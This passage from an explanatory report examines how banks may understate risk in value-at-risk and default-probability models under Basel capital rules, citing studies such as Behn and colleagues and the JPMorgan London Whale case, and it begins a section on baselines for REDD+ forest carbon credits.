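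They then compared each bank with itself at other times, controlling for anything that affected all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter. Greater risk-taking alone can't explain this, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, and its losses should still exceed that VaR on one day in 100. If losses are normally distributed, the effect corresponds to understating VaR by roughly 20%.

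The link between lower equity and more exceptions was stronger where a bank had more to gain. It was concentrated in banks with large trading businesses, and it nearly doubled after a bank's share price fell by at least 5% in a quarter, a fall that makes raising capital harder. In the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, equity one standard deviation lower was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

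Begley and colleagues also compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with three or fewer exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay green and has a reason to be careful. A bank with four to eight can expect to be yellow anyway and already bears much of the burden of extra scrutiny. Its model is unlikely to be much worse than that of a bank just below the boundary, but it has less to lose from understating its risk.

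Banks in the lower group averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, and banks in the higher group averaged 2.38. Among banks close to the boundary, with two to seven past exceptions, the averages were 0.50 below it and 2.48 above it. The link with low equity was also stronger above the boundary.

This jump is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 24 observations lie in the higher group, and if exceptions cluster, banks with several recent ones will tend to have more even if nobody is gaming. Begley and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the boundary at three, five and six past exceptions, where incentives do not change. The extra effect of low equity was not statistically significant at these false boundaries. But in the full sample it had the same sign and was about 60% as large as at the true boundary, where it was only marginally significant. The contrast was clearer close to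 the boundary, but that comparison uses only 67 observations.

The sums involved were modest for most banks. In 2008 the capital requirement for trading risk averaged 4.1% of banks' core capital, so understating VaR by a fifth would have freed only about 1% of core capital. At the most exposed bank the requirement was 13.3%. Begley and colleagues point out that the requirement averaged about half of a year's dividends, which may matter to a bank trying not to cut its dividend.

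### Slow models or strategic ones

The rival explanation is that the models simply failed in the crisis, especially at the banks that were losing money. Begley and colleagues think this unlikely because banks update their models often. They also left out 2007, when the models were most likely to be out of date, and the result barely changed. When they allowed for each bank's recent exceptions, the effect of equity shrank by about a quarter but remained significant.

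*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) used daily figures that five large US banks supplied to the Federal Reserve. Its findings make the rival explanation more plausible. Before June 2007 the banks had almost no exceptions, and their average VaR was roughly twice the loss they actually exceeded on 1% of days. During the crisis, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days at three banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. The VaRs rose over months, while profits and losses swung from day to day.

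The banks estimated VaR from one to five years of past market data, on average about three. Suppose a bank sets VaR at the eighth-worst result in the last 750 days, and markets have been turbulent for one quarter. Even if all eight of the worst days fall in that quarter, losses will exceed VaR on about one turbulent day in eight. A bank can therefore update its data every day and still set VaR much too low.

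A model that adjusts slowly could also produce the link with equity. If a bank loses more than it expected, its equity falls, and the same model is still too slow in the next quarter. The two banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's data whose VaRs adjusted least also reported a number of very large losses. When Begley and colleagues excluded mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the effect of equity disappeared in their preferred comparison. This result is consistent with models failing only in turbulent markets, but also with banks understating their risk only when capital was scarce.

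Slow models probably explain most of the rise in exceptions, since even banks that adjusted relatively well had too many. The link with equity makes it likely that some banks also strategically understated their risk, but the 20% estimate is too uncertain to rely on. The two explanations overlap, because a bank that is short of capital has a reason to put off replacing a slow model and can do so without falsifying anything.

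Sizova's evidence on model changes fits this. In a sample of 17 banks from 2002 to 2019, each extra exception in the past year made a bank about four percentage points less likely to switch to a stricter model in a given quarter. Of the 252 model changes the banks disclosed, 146 lowered their capital requirements. Some of these reductions may have corrected the earlier overstatement, so the count alone doesn't show gaming.

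### What backtesting detects, and when

Under the worked example's assumptions, one year of data exposes a large understatement of VaR but not a small one. A bank that understates its VaR by 19% has an 87% chance of leaving the green zone, but at 5% the chance is only 25%, too close to the honest bank's 10.8% for a supervisor to tell the two banks apart.

Even the larger understatements lower a bank's capital requirement until the exceptions accumulate. A bank that understates its VaR by 11.7% immediately reduces its requirement by the same percentage, and its fifth exception arrives on average after 250 trading days. Supervisors formally count exceptions only once a quarter, which can add to the delay. Exceptions accumulate much faster in a crisis, and the Swiss bank UBS had 25 in a single quarter. By then a bank has already suffered the losses, and the higher multiplier takes effect when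 new capital is hardest to raise.

Supervisors may also disregard exceptions. The Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Swiss regulator disregarded those from the first quarter of 2020 when they set that year's capital requirements, because markets had been so volatile. This follows the Committee's reasoning that banks' requirements should not rise because of a shock that nearly every model missed. But it also spared any bank that had been understating its risk before the pandemic a higher requirement.

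More data makes the test more accurate. With 1,000 days of data and a limit of 15 exceptions, a supervisor would wrongly reject about 5% of accurate models and wrongly accept about 15% of models with 98% coverage. But collecting that much data takes four years, and the banks in Sizova's sample changed their models about once a year.

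## Comparing the same borrowers under different rules: bank credit models

Loan models are harder to backtest than trading models because defaults are rare. If a bank reports a 0.38% probability of default for companies whose true probability is 0.49%, a supervisor using the usual 5% significance level would need about 21,000 such companies for an 80% chance of detecting the error within a year, even if defaults were independent. The 45 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied had about 1,100 model-based corporate loans each in 2008.

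Several economists have instead compared the PDs that different banks report for the same company at the same time. This works even if the company never defaults. Unlike a count of defaults, the comparison can also help explain why the estimates differ if a low PD reduces required capital for only one of the banks.

### From a PD to a capital requirement

The IRB formula has four inputs: the PD; the loss given default (LGD), which is the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default; the exposure at default, which is the amount the borrower would owe at that point; and the loan's maturity. Under the foundation version of the rules, a bank estimates only the PD and the regulator sets standard values for the rest. Under the advanced version, the bank estimates all four.

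In the years these comparisons cover, the Basel Committee's formula for loans to large companies was

*K* = 1.06 × LGD × [*N*((*G*(PD) + √*R* × *G*(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*)) − PD] × *A*

*K* is the capital requirement for each euro of exposure, and the risk weight is *K* divided by 8%. *N* is the cumulative normal distribution and *G* is its inverse. *R* is the assumed correlation between companies' fortunes, and *A* adjusts for a maturity of *M* years:

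*R* = 0.12 + 0.12 × *e*^(−50 × PD)

*A* = (1 + (*M* − 2.5) × *b*) / (1 − 1.5 × *b*), where *b* = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

*Lending in a Crisis under Model-Based Regulation* (Fiordelisi, Fusi and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to models published by Robert Merton in 1974 and Oldrich Vasicek in 2002. In Merton's model, a company defaults when its assets are worth less than its debts. The term beginning with *N* is the company's PD in a downturn so severe that it is expected only once in 1,000 years. The formula then subtracts the ordinary PD, because a bank should cover its average losses from interest and provisions.

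For the loan in the opening example, the PD is 0.38%, the LGD is 45% and the maturity is 2.5 years. In the severe downturn the PD rises to 8.3%. The loss beyond the average is therefore 45% of the 7.9-point increase in PD, or about 3.6% of the loan. The maturity adjustment and the factor of 1.06 raise this to the 5.19% that the bank must hold.

The downturn multiplies a safe company's PD by more than a risky one's. A PD of 0.38% rises 22-fold, while a PD of 5% rises less than sixfold. Required capital therefore climbs steeply at low PDs and then flattens. The table shows what a bank saves on a €10 million loan by cutting the PD by 0.1 percentage points.

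| PD before | PD after | Capital before | Capital after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1% | €372,000 | €251,000 | €121,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | €590,000 | €532,000 | €58,000 |
| 1.1% | 1.0% | €810,000 | €783,000 | €27,000 |
| 5.1% | 5.0% | €1,279,000 | €1,271,000 | €8,000 |

About three quarters of the model-based German loans had PDs of roughly 1% or less, where the curve is steep. The current rules drop the factor of 1.06 and lower the standard LGD for most companies to 40%. These changes scale down all the requirements without changing the curve's shape.

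### What approval involves

Supervisors approve a model before anyone knows how the new loans will perform. For the largest euro-area banks, the European Central Bank (ECB) now runs this process, which Beyer and Kund (2026) describe in *Severity over quantity*. A bank requests an inspection when it wants to use a new model or materially change an existing one. Inspectors visit the bank, list the model's deficiencies and rank each from F1 (low severity) to F4 (very high). The ECB's Supervisory Board then makes the findings binding, and the bank must correct the deficiencies by a deadline. If the model seems to understate risk, the ECB can raise the bank's capital requirement in the meantime, for example by multiplying its estimated probabilities of default by a set factor.

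Between 2014 and 2020, 267 inspections ended with such an increase, together adding at least €10 billion to required capital. The severity of the deficiencies, rather than their number, explained most of the increase. The severe ones mainly concerned how banks handled their data. This looks more like carelessness than strategy, although a bank has less reason to look for data errors that lower its capital requirement than for those that raise it.

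Even after the supervisor approves a model, a loan officer who finds its result unreasonable can override it. The supervisor may demand a new model if overrides happen too often, but leaving an unfavourable fact out of the inputs doesn't count as an override.

### One company, two sets of rules

Because German supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time, some portfolios moved to the new rules later than others. Until a portfolio moved, an unsecured loan to a company without an external rating had a fixed risk weight of 100%, whatever probability of default (PD) the bank estimated. The bank still had to report PDs for these loans, because supervisors used them to judge the model. Two banks could therefore each estimate a PD for the same company when only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement.

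Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. The table below covers loans from the same 45 banks between 2008 and 2012.

| Average | Portfolios awaiting approval | Model-based portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Reported PD | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Risk weight under the IRB formula | 59% | 49% |
| Loss the bank first recorded | 0.49% | 0.51% |
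| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The model-based loans had lower estimated probabilities of default (PDs) but defaulted more often. If the low PDs had come from better measurement, they should have matched actual defaults more closely than the PDs that didn't count toward capital requirements. Instead, they were below the actual default rate in all five years, through both a recession and a recovery. The models that supervisors approved early were slightly better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't, so their low PDs did not come from an inability to rank borrowers.

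These averages could still reflect different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues compared PDs for the same company in the same year, using 50,798 observations of companies with loans in both kinds of portfolio. The PD that affected capital was 29% lower than the one that did not, or 22% lower after they also allowed for differences between banks in each year.

At the median PD, removing a gap of that size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Behn and colleagues describe the requirement as lower by the same percentages, but it is 11% to 15% lower than it would be without the gap.

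Part of the gap may come from caution among banks waiting for approval. They have a reason to submit PDs that will withstand scrutiny, and the PDs in those portfolios were somewhat higher than the default rate. The comparison shows that PDs were lower where they affected capital, but default rates are needed to tell which of the two estimates was right.

### How much capital was missing

To estimate the total effect, Behn and colleagues sorted the model-based loans into four equal groups by reported PD and replaced each group's average PD with its actual default rate. In the safest group, the average PD was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted within a year. The substitution raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of all the loans from €45.6 billion to €80.3 billion, a shortfall of €34.7 billion, or 76% of the existing requirement. The safest group accounted for €24.4 billion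 of the shortfall.

This figure is much larger than the 12.5% to 17.5% because it includes every reason for a low PD, including honest mistakes. Sorting loans by PD also exaggerates the problem among the safest ones. If honest estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the ones that are too low will collect in the group with the lowest PDs, and that group will default more often than reported. But the riskiest group should then default less often than reported, and it defaulted 1.2 times as often as reported. Honest errors therefore can't explain the whole shortfall, though they probably explain some of the large gap in the safest group.

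The same-company comparison avoids this sorting problem because Behn and colleagues grouped companies by their average PD across lenders at the start of the data. The PD that affected capital was about 30% lower than the one that did not for companies below the median, and about 12% lower for those above it. The gap was larger where the formula is steeper, as we would expect if banks were gaming the formula.

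### Old customers and new loans

Behn and colleagues followed bank-customer pairs through the change and found no significant fall in existing customers' PDs when their portfolios moved. The PDs should have fallen if banks had simply lowered them once they affected capital. They counted a pair as having moved only when the bank made the customer a new loan and so had to reassess them, which gave the bank an opportunity to lower the PD. The estimated change was a fall of about 2%, or a rise of about 5% after allowing for each bank's circumstances in each year. Both estimates are precise enough to rule out a fall of 22%.

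The bias seems to have arisen in newer lending. Among model-based loans, banks underestimated defaults more for loans made in 2007, the first year of the new rules, than for loans made in 2006. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points for defaults measured from 2009 and about 1 point from 2010. No such difference appeared among loans in portfolios awaiting approval, although the 2009 estimate for those loans is too imprecise to rule out a similar one.

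One explanation is that loan officers left unfavourable information out of new ratings. A supervisor would notice if a whole portfolio's PDs fell on the day it moved, but a new borrower has no earlier PD at that bank for comparison. This is permissible-assumption gaming or close to it, depending on what the officers knew and what the rules required.

The pattern also fits the selection effect described in the opening section, in which the bank with the lowest PD wins the loan. Once low PDs reduce required capital, a bank can compete harder for companies whose risk its model underestimates. The PDs on its new loans are then too low even if nobody has deliberately understated the risk. After the reform, the 45 banks expanded their lending by about 9% relative to other German banks, with the largest increases going to companies with low PDs. Comparing two banks' estimates for the same company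 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the bank with the model-based loan may have pursued the company for its low PD.

Behn and colleagues concede that such selection may occur, but they think interest rates show that banks knew about the risk. The same company in the same year paid 1 to 2 percentage points more interest on model-based loans, and supervisors did not see these rates.

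The interest rates are informative but less reliable than the PDs. The register doesn't record them, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayment patterns and companies' accounts, and the same-company comparison has only 1,677 observations. Rates also depend on factors other than default risk, such as the customer's bargaining power. *Predicting Credit Deterioration*, a Swedish study by Kärnä and Östling Svensson, found that PDs prepared for banks' accounts tracked overall changes in credit risk well but explained little of the variation between borrowers, and that lending rates provided only limited information.

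If rigid models caused the mismatch, it should have been smaller under the advanced approach, which gives banks more discretion than the foundation approach. It was larger, with lower risk weights and higher losses, but these differences were mostly not statistically significant in the strictest comparisons. The advanced approach also gives banks no extra freedom over the probability of default (PD), so this test does not establish whether rigid PD models caused the mismatch.

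### Banks short of capital

Among German loans covered by banks' own risk models, a bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower reported a probability of default about 2% lower for the same company in the same year. Honest error could make these estimates too low everywhere, but there is no obvious reason for it to vary with the lender's capital.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar link in the United States, where groups of banks often share a large loan. Fifteen of the largest banks had to report their PDs for such loans to supervisors every quarter. The data cover 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, Plosser and Santos measured how far each bank's PD was from the median reported PD. One bank's PDs were on average 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

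A bank whose ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets was one percentage point lower reported PDs that were 0.07 percentage points lower relative to the median. Across whole portfolios, the gap in PDs between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached about one percentage point, enough to change risk-weighted assets by a third. Low PDs can't have caused the low capital ratios, because a lower PD makes a bank's ratio look higher.

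To test whether banks with little capital are just more optimistic or more tolerant of risk, Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself at other times. A bank's PDs were still lower when it had less capital. The link was also stronger for private companies, where banks have more discretion, than for public ones.

They also considered whether selection could explain the link between capital and PDs. A bank that joins only the loans it likes will tend to have low PDs for them. But the bank that arranges a loan is usually committed to it for other reasons, such as its fees and its relationship with the borrower. The link was stronger among arranging banks in the first quarter after a loan began than in the full sample, so selection is a less likely explanation here than it is for the German results.

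The American comparison has its own weaknesses. The median estimate can itself be wrong, and for at least half the loans it came from no more than two banks, so it was often just the midpoint between them. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their PDs did not yet determine their capital requirements. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large American banks' estimates for shared loans and found that PDs differed substantially but that only a few banks were systematically high or low. Most of the variation between banks may therefore be unrelated to capital.

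The American link with capital was strongest for risky borrowers, while the German bias was largest for safe ones. This may be partly because the German figures are percentage differences and the American ones are differences in percentage points. If a bank understated every PD by a fifth, its estimate would be 0.02 percentage points too low for a borrower with a PD of 0.1%, and a full point too low for one with a PD of 5%. Reducing the PD by the same proportion also saves more capital on a risky loan. Halving a PD of 0.1% on a €10 million loan frees about €85,000, whereas halving a PD of 2% frees about €191,000.

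Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, studied whole banks instead of individual borrowers, following 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After a bank received approval to use its own models, its ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets fell by 2.9 percentage points, from an average of 51.5%. For the average bank, this raised the reported capital ratio from 10.6% to 11.2% without any new capital.

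The rules' designers intended some fall, and banks may also have moved into safer loans. When Mariathasan and Merrouche allowed for the mix of loans, the average effect was no longer statistically significant, though only 148 observations had the necessary detail. The effect remained significant for banks with less capital, a group that included every bank with capital up to one standard deviation above the average. In the full sample, the result also held when they drew the line at the average.

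Supervision varies across the 21 countries, so the results can be compared under stricter and looser oversight. Risk weights fell less where rules on external auditors were stronger, and more where one supervisor oversaw many banks that used their own models. If the models were flawed but banks were using them honestly, the fall should depend less on supervision. Among banks that later failed or needed rescue, reported risk rose beforehand at those using standard risk weights, but not at those using their own models. It fell at the weakly capitalised banks in the second group.

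Better measurement does not explain these results, and honest error alone explains them poorly. The American evidence also makes it unlikely that selection explains them fully. Some banks probably did deliberately understate PDs to reduce their capital requirements, as some probably did with VaR. But the German 22% to 29% is an estimate of the capital rule's effect on reported PDs, including any selection it caused, and not of deliberate understatement alone.

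### Newer models

The German data end in 2012, and supervision has since become stricter. In *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, a European Banking Authority staff paper, Casellina and colleagues (2026) tested PD models across the European Union. The consultancy iason summarises the results for loans to small and medium-sized companies. A standard binomial test, which treats defaults as independent, found miscalibrated PDs for 16.7% of exposures. Under more realistic assumptions the share was about 3%, and it declined over time. Correcting the errors would lower banks' core capital ratios by only 0.04 to 0.10 percentage points.

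These figures are the best recent evidence in favour of banks' own credit models. They suggest that large errors like those in the German data are now uncommon, at least for smaller companies. But a backtest will pass many PDs that are 22% too low, for the reason given at the start of this section.

The German comparison is hard to repeat because it relied on a transition that was due to end after about five years. Fiordelisi and colleagues made a similar comparison during the pandemic, between banks that used their own models and banks on standard risk weights, using very large loans, mostly of €300 million or more. In 2020 the model-using banks raised their PDs for the same company by more than the other banks did, even though this increased their capital requirements. Those close to their minimum capital also cut lending more sharply. They would have had less need to do so if they could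 set PDs as they pleased. The models evidently respond to bad news even when this is expensive for the bank, but that does not show that the PDs were high enough beforehand, since a PD that starts too low has further to rise.

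## Lowering reported risk through permitted modelling choices

A bank can lower its reported risk without entering any false numbers if the rules let it choose between methods that produce different results. In credit models, these choices are spread over hundreds of parameters that outsiders never see. Value-at-risk (VaR) models are easier to study because banks publish some of the main choices they make in them.

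### Three choices in a VaR model

A bank first chooses how to simulate losses. Historical simulation applies the price changes of past days to the bank's current positions. With 250 past days, a 99% VaR depends on the worst two or three. Monte Carlo simulation uses past data to estimate how much prices vary and move together, then generates thousands of random days, including combinations of price changes that have never happened. It needs more assumptions than historical simulation, and a bank that assumes a normal distribution will generate too few large losses.

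The bank can also calculate the loss over a ten-day holding period directly or scale up its one-day VaR by the square root of ten. Scaling is accurate if each day's result is independent of the last and equally volatile. The scaled figure is too high if losses tend to reverse the next day, and too low if they tend to continue.

Finally, the bank decides how much past data to use. The rules required at least one year and allowed more.

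Suppose a trading desk had the following results over 20 days, in millions of euros, with losses as positive numbers and gains as negative ones:

3, −2, 9, 1, −4, 7, 2, −1, 8, −3, 1, −2, 3, 0, −1, 4, 2, −3, 1, −2

To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a 90% VaR, the smallest figure that losses exceeded on no more than 10% of days. Over all 20 days, two losses may exceed it, so VaR is the third-largest loss, €7 million. Over the last ten days, only one loss may exceed it, so VaR is the second-largest loss in that period, €3 million.

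If the rules ask for a two-day VaR, the desk can multiply its one-day VaR of €7 million by the square root of two, which gives €9.9 million. Or it can add up the daily results in ten separate pairs and take the second-largest loss, which is only €5 million because two of the three big losses are each paired with a gain.

| Calculation | VaR |
|---|---|
| One day, using all 20 days | €7.0m |
| One day, using the last ten days | €3.0m |
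| Two days, scaled from the €7 million | €9.9m |
| Two days, from ten separate pairs | €5.0m |
| Two days, from all 19 overlapping pairs | €9.0m |

No option always gives the lowest figure. If the turbulent ten days had come last, the short window would have given €8 million instead of €3 million. A bank that wants a low figure therefore has to know its data or try several methods and compare the results.

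Two options for each of the three choices make eight models. Suppose their VaR estimates are independent and vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 10%. A bank that picks one model in advance will be right on average, but one that runs all eight and keeps the lowest estimate will understate VaR by about 14% on average, although none of the models is biased. Eliasson and Fosgerau's selection effect works in the same way, except that here the bank does the selecting. Real models are estimated from shared data, so their errors are correlated and the understatement is smaller. Developers of forest carbon projects and carmakers preparing a test vehicle have similar choices.

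### What 17 banks chose

For *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, a 2024 draft, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected what 17 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe disclosed about these choices between 2002 and 2019. They compared the banks' reported VaRs, controlling for total assets, profits and market volatility. By their most cautious estimates, the reported VaR was about 10% higher when a bank used Monte Carlo simulation, 13% higher when it scaled up a one-day figure, and 50% higher when it used more than a year of data.

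The 50% estimate is the least reliable of these figures. Only one bank changed its data window during the period, so the estimate compares different banks, and total assets are a poor guide to how much a bank trades. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which trade heavily for their size, both used long windows for all or nearly all of the quarters in the data. Banks with long windows also had about 40% more exceptions, which is easier to explain if they took more risk than if their models were more cautious.

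The 10% for Monte Carlo simulation comes from comparing each bank with itself, but only seven banks changed their method, and the estimate is marginally significant. Without 2008 and 2009, it falls to 7% and is no longer significant. Comparing different banks in the same quarter gives a larger and clearer difference of 19%, but this could be because banks using historical simulation hold safer positions. According to the abstract of the published version, by Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026), banks with a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk while reporting lower risk, which counts against this explanation.

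Banks with little equity tended to choose looser methods. In the draft's estimates, halving a bank's ratio of equity to assets lowers the probability that it uses each of the stricter methods by 14 to 24 percentage points. For the simulation method, this relationship holds when a bank is compared with itself at other times, so lasting differences in skill or culture between banks can't explain it.

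The draft contradicts itself about the holding period. Its introduction says weakly capitalised banks were less likely to calculate a ten-day VaR directly, but its regressions show they were less likely to use a figure scaled up from a shorter period, which was the higher of the two in this sample. Only the regressions fit the claim that these banks chose looser methods. An earlier version, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2019), in *Risk Modelling*, held that scaling and longer data windows could help distressed banks report *less* risk.

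The holding-period measure is also doubtful. It records whether a bank published only a one-day VaR, which the researchers then scaled to ten days. But a bank that published a ten-day figure may have scaled it too. American banks have also had to calculate a ten-day VaR explicitly since 2013, so for them it was hardly a choice. The holding-period result is best set aside. The result for simulation methods is more consistent across the versions.

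Mariathasan and colleagues also looked at model changes that needed a supervisor's approval. Banks with less equity were less likely to move to a stricter model but no more likely to move to a looser one. The draft suggests that supervisors rejected the looser models, which assumes that weak banks applied for them more often. A simpler reading is that banks short of capital kept their existing models, which also saves capital and needs no approval.

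### Identical portfolios, different answers

Banks' published figures differ partly because their positions differ. The Basel Committee examined the public data and found disclosures too poor to show how much of the variation reflected real risk, the newspaper Investment Executive reported. Regulators therefore gave banks identical invented portfolios and asked each to run its own model.

Fifteen international banks took part in the first exercise, published in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013). For the most diversified portfolio, capital requirements ranged from €13.4 million to €34.2 million, partly because supervisors had set different multipliers for different banks. A second exercise later that year found that results diverged more as positions became more complex, and confirmed that modelling choices were a significant cause, according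 to Investment Executive. The European Banking Authority ran a similar exercise in parallel, described in its *Report on variability of Risk Weighted Assets for Market Risk Portfolios* (2013).

These exercises show that risk estimates depend on the model as well as the portfolio, but not that anyone chose a model because it gave a low estimate. Suppose 15 honest teams produce estimates that vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 25%. On average, the lowest will be about 43% too low and the highest 43% too high, so the highest will be roughly two and a half times the lowest, much like the actual results. The spread can't show whether honest teams would differ by that much, which is a matter of judgement.

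A narrow spread in the risk estimates would not be reassuring by itself either, since all 15 banks could have made the same optimistic assumption. To find gaming, a regulator would need to know whether the same banks report low risk on portfolio after portfolio, and whether those banks are short of capital. The regulator would also need some idea of the true risk, but an invented portfolio has no actual gains or losses to compare with the estimates.

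### JPMorgan's new model

The best-documented case is JPMorgan's. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) reconstructs it from emails, recorded calls and interviews. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders bought and sold so many credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default, that people in the market nicknamed one trader the London Whale. The positions lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

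In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days. Senior executives temporarily raised the bank-wide limit after risk staff told them that a new model was nearly ready and should cut the office's VaR by 44%. When the model came into use at the end of the month, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. During that quarter the traders increased their net positions from $51 billion to $157 billion.

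The bank published this VaR and checked it against its own limits, so the office's immediate gain from a lower figure was being allowed to keep trading. Executives had also told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets.

An internal review group approved the model. The model's author had never built a VaR model before and worked for a trading manager who thought the old one overstated risk. The reviewers did little backtesting. They knew the model relied on staff copying data into spreadsheets by hand, and they accepted a promise to automate it, which the office never kept. The bank's main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, was told of the change and the expected fall in VaR but raised no questions at the time.

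The bank's task force reported in January 2013 that the spreadsheets contained an error. To measure how much a rate had changed, the author meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the formula divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, the change is 40% of the average but only 20% of the sum. The mistake probably halved the volatility that the model measured. In May 2012 the bank returned to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

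The investigators did not show that anyone made this mistake on purpose. But it halved VaR, which was the result the office wanted. If it had doubled VaR, the office would have looked for the cause. Pressure for a low figure can therefore bias a model even if every mistake in it is accidental, because mistakes that lower the figure are less likely to be caught.

The traders' valuations are a purer example of gaming permitted assumptions. Accounting rules let them value a position at a representative price between what buyers offered and what sellers asked. They had generally used the midpoint, but from January they moved towards whichever end made their losses look smaller. In May the bank's controllers concluded that the prices were acceptable because nearly all of them lay within the permitted range. In July, although the range had not changed, the bank cut its reported first-quarter profit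 by $459 million after emails and recorded calls made it doubt that the traders had chosen the prices in good faith.

### Telling strategy from judgement

Most cases have no recorded calls, so a reviewer must infer motive from the pattern of choices. As with probabilities of default, the most useful evidence is whether choices match the incentive, so the link with equity in Mariathasan and colleagues' data is more informative than any difference between methods. That link is not conclusive, because a bank short of capital may also lack the money for an elaborate model.

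Most of the model changes in Sizova's sample lowered capital requirements, but some may have corrected earlier overstatements of risk. A reviewer needs to know whether the old model overstated risk before drawing conclusions from the direction of a change.

The timing of a model change can help show whether it was made to lower reported risk, if the dates are precise enough. JPMorgan began work on its model in 2011, before it breached its risk limit, so the model's adoption within days of the breach is weaker evidence than it seems. It is more revealing that the bank's Chief Investment Office pressed the reviewers to hurry once it was over the limit, and that executives knew the likely result before the review was finished. The office probably wouldn't have pressed as hard for a model that doubled its reported risk.

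A reviewer who sees every model a bank tried, with the results of each, can ask why the bank kept the one with the lowest risk estimate, rather than only whether the submitted model is defensible. Supervisors could require banks to record every version they run and to choose a method before seeing its effect on capital. An experienced modeller could still guess the effect without running anything, but these rules would make it harder to try many versions and show only one. They would also protect an honest bank, which could point to the cautious options it had adopted.

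### Why it is hard to punish

A supervisor that wants to penalise a permitted modelling choice has to show that the bank made it for the wrong reason, which is harder than showing that data are false. The bank can nearly always give a respectable reason, such as that historical simulation is simpler to run and explain than Monte Carlo.

*Benchmarking of Market Risk Models For Determining Own Funds Requirements* notes that some banks have publicly announced programmes to reduce their risk-weighted assets by optimising the output of their models. Investors may well see such programmes as good management.

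Backtesting seldom catches such choices. In Mariathasan and colleagues' data, a bank's simulation method and holding period made no clear difference to its chance of a penalty. A bank whose VaR is 20% too high can switch to a method that gives a figure 10% lower and still report 8% more than it should. Its capital requirement falls and its exceptions stay rare. The bank loses a margin that it may need in the next crisis, though some would not call the switch gaming, since the new figure is closer to the truth. *The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book*, which examines the newer tests for trading desks, also finds that the backtests give banks no incentive to use better risk models.

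Regulators can limit banks' modelling choices. The Basel Committee's current rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), require banks to calculate the stressed-market part of their capital requirement using the 12 months in which their portfolio would have lost most, searching back at least to 2007. Banks can no longer choose a quiet year for that calculation. Mariathasan and colleagues suggest going further, for example by requiring Monte Carlo simulation or setting minimum values for the results of other methods.

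Defenders of modelling discretion reply that somebody has to make these choices, and that a regulator's choice is also a judgement and may not suit every bank. A long window makes the estimate steadier but slower to react when markets turn, and scaling suits simple positions better than options. Defenders also worry that if every bank must use the same method, they will all miss the same risks. Mariathasan and colleagues share this worry, having noticed that banks' models were becoming more alike.

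This argument is a good defence of differences between models, including some of the large differences in the hypothetical portfolios. But a shortage of capital doesn't make a method more accurate, so the argument does little to defend a pattern of banks choosing methods that give lower risk estimates when they are short of capital.

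## Reconstructing what would have happened: forest carbon baselines

A forest project's baseline predicts how much forest would be lost without the project. Nobody can observe that loss once the project goes ahead, so researchers have to estimate it from similar forests without a project. By contrast, supervisors can eventually compare a bank's forecasts with its losses.

REDD+ (Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and forest Degradation) projects protect tropical forest and sell carbon credits to pay for it. Each credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere, and buyers use it to offset a tonne of their own emissions. Most of the research concerns projects under Verra, which runs the largest certification scheme in the voluntary market.

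### How a project earns credits

The developer chooses a method that Verra has approved and writes the baseline. Under the methods most existing projects used, the developer selected a reference region that faced similar pressures, measured how fast it had lost forest over roughly the previous ten years, and used that rate to forecast losses in the project area. The baseline stayed fixed for ten years. An auditor reviewed the project against Verra's rules, and every one to five years an auditor checked how much forest had been lost. Verra issued credits for the baseline minus the observed loss, after a deduction for clearing that the project had pushed elsewhere.

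Suppose a project covers 100,000 hectares and its baseline is a loss of 2% in a year, or 2,000 hectares. The forest actually loses 0.7%, or 700 hectares, so the project earns credits for 1,300 hectares. But similar forests without a project lost 0.8% that year. At that rate, the project forest would have lost 800 hectares without the project, so the project saved only 100. At 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, the developer sells 390,000 credits for a saving of 30,000 tonnes.

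The size of the saving is much less certain than the over-crediting. The saving would double to 200 hectares if the comparison forests had lost 0.9%, and fall to zero if they had lost 0.7%. But they would have had to lose 2% to justify all the credits.

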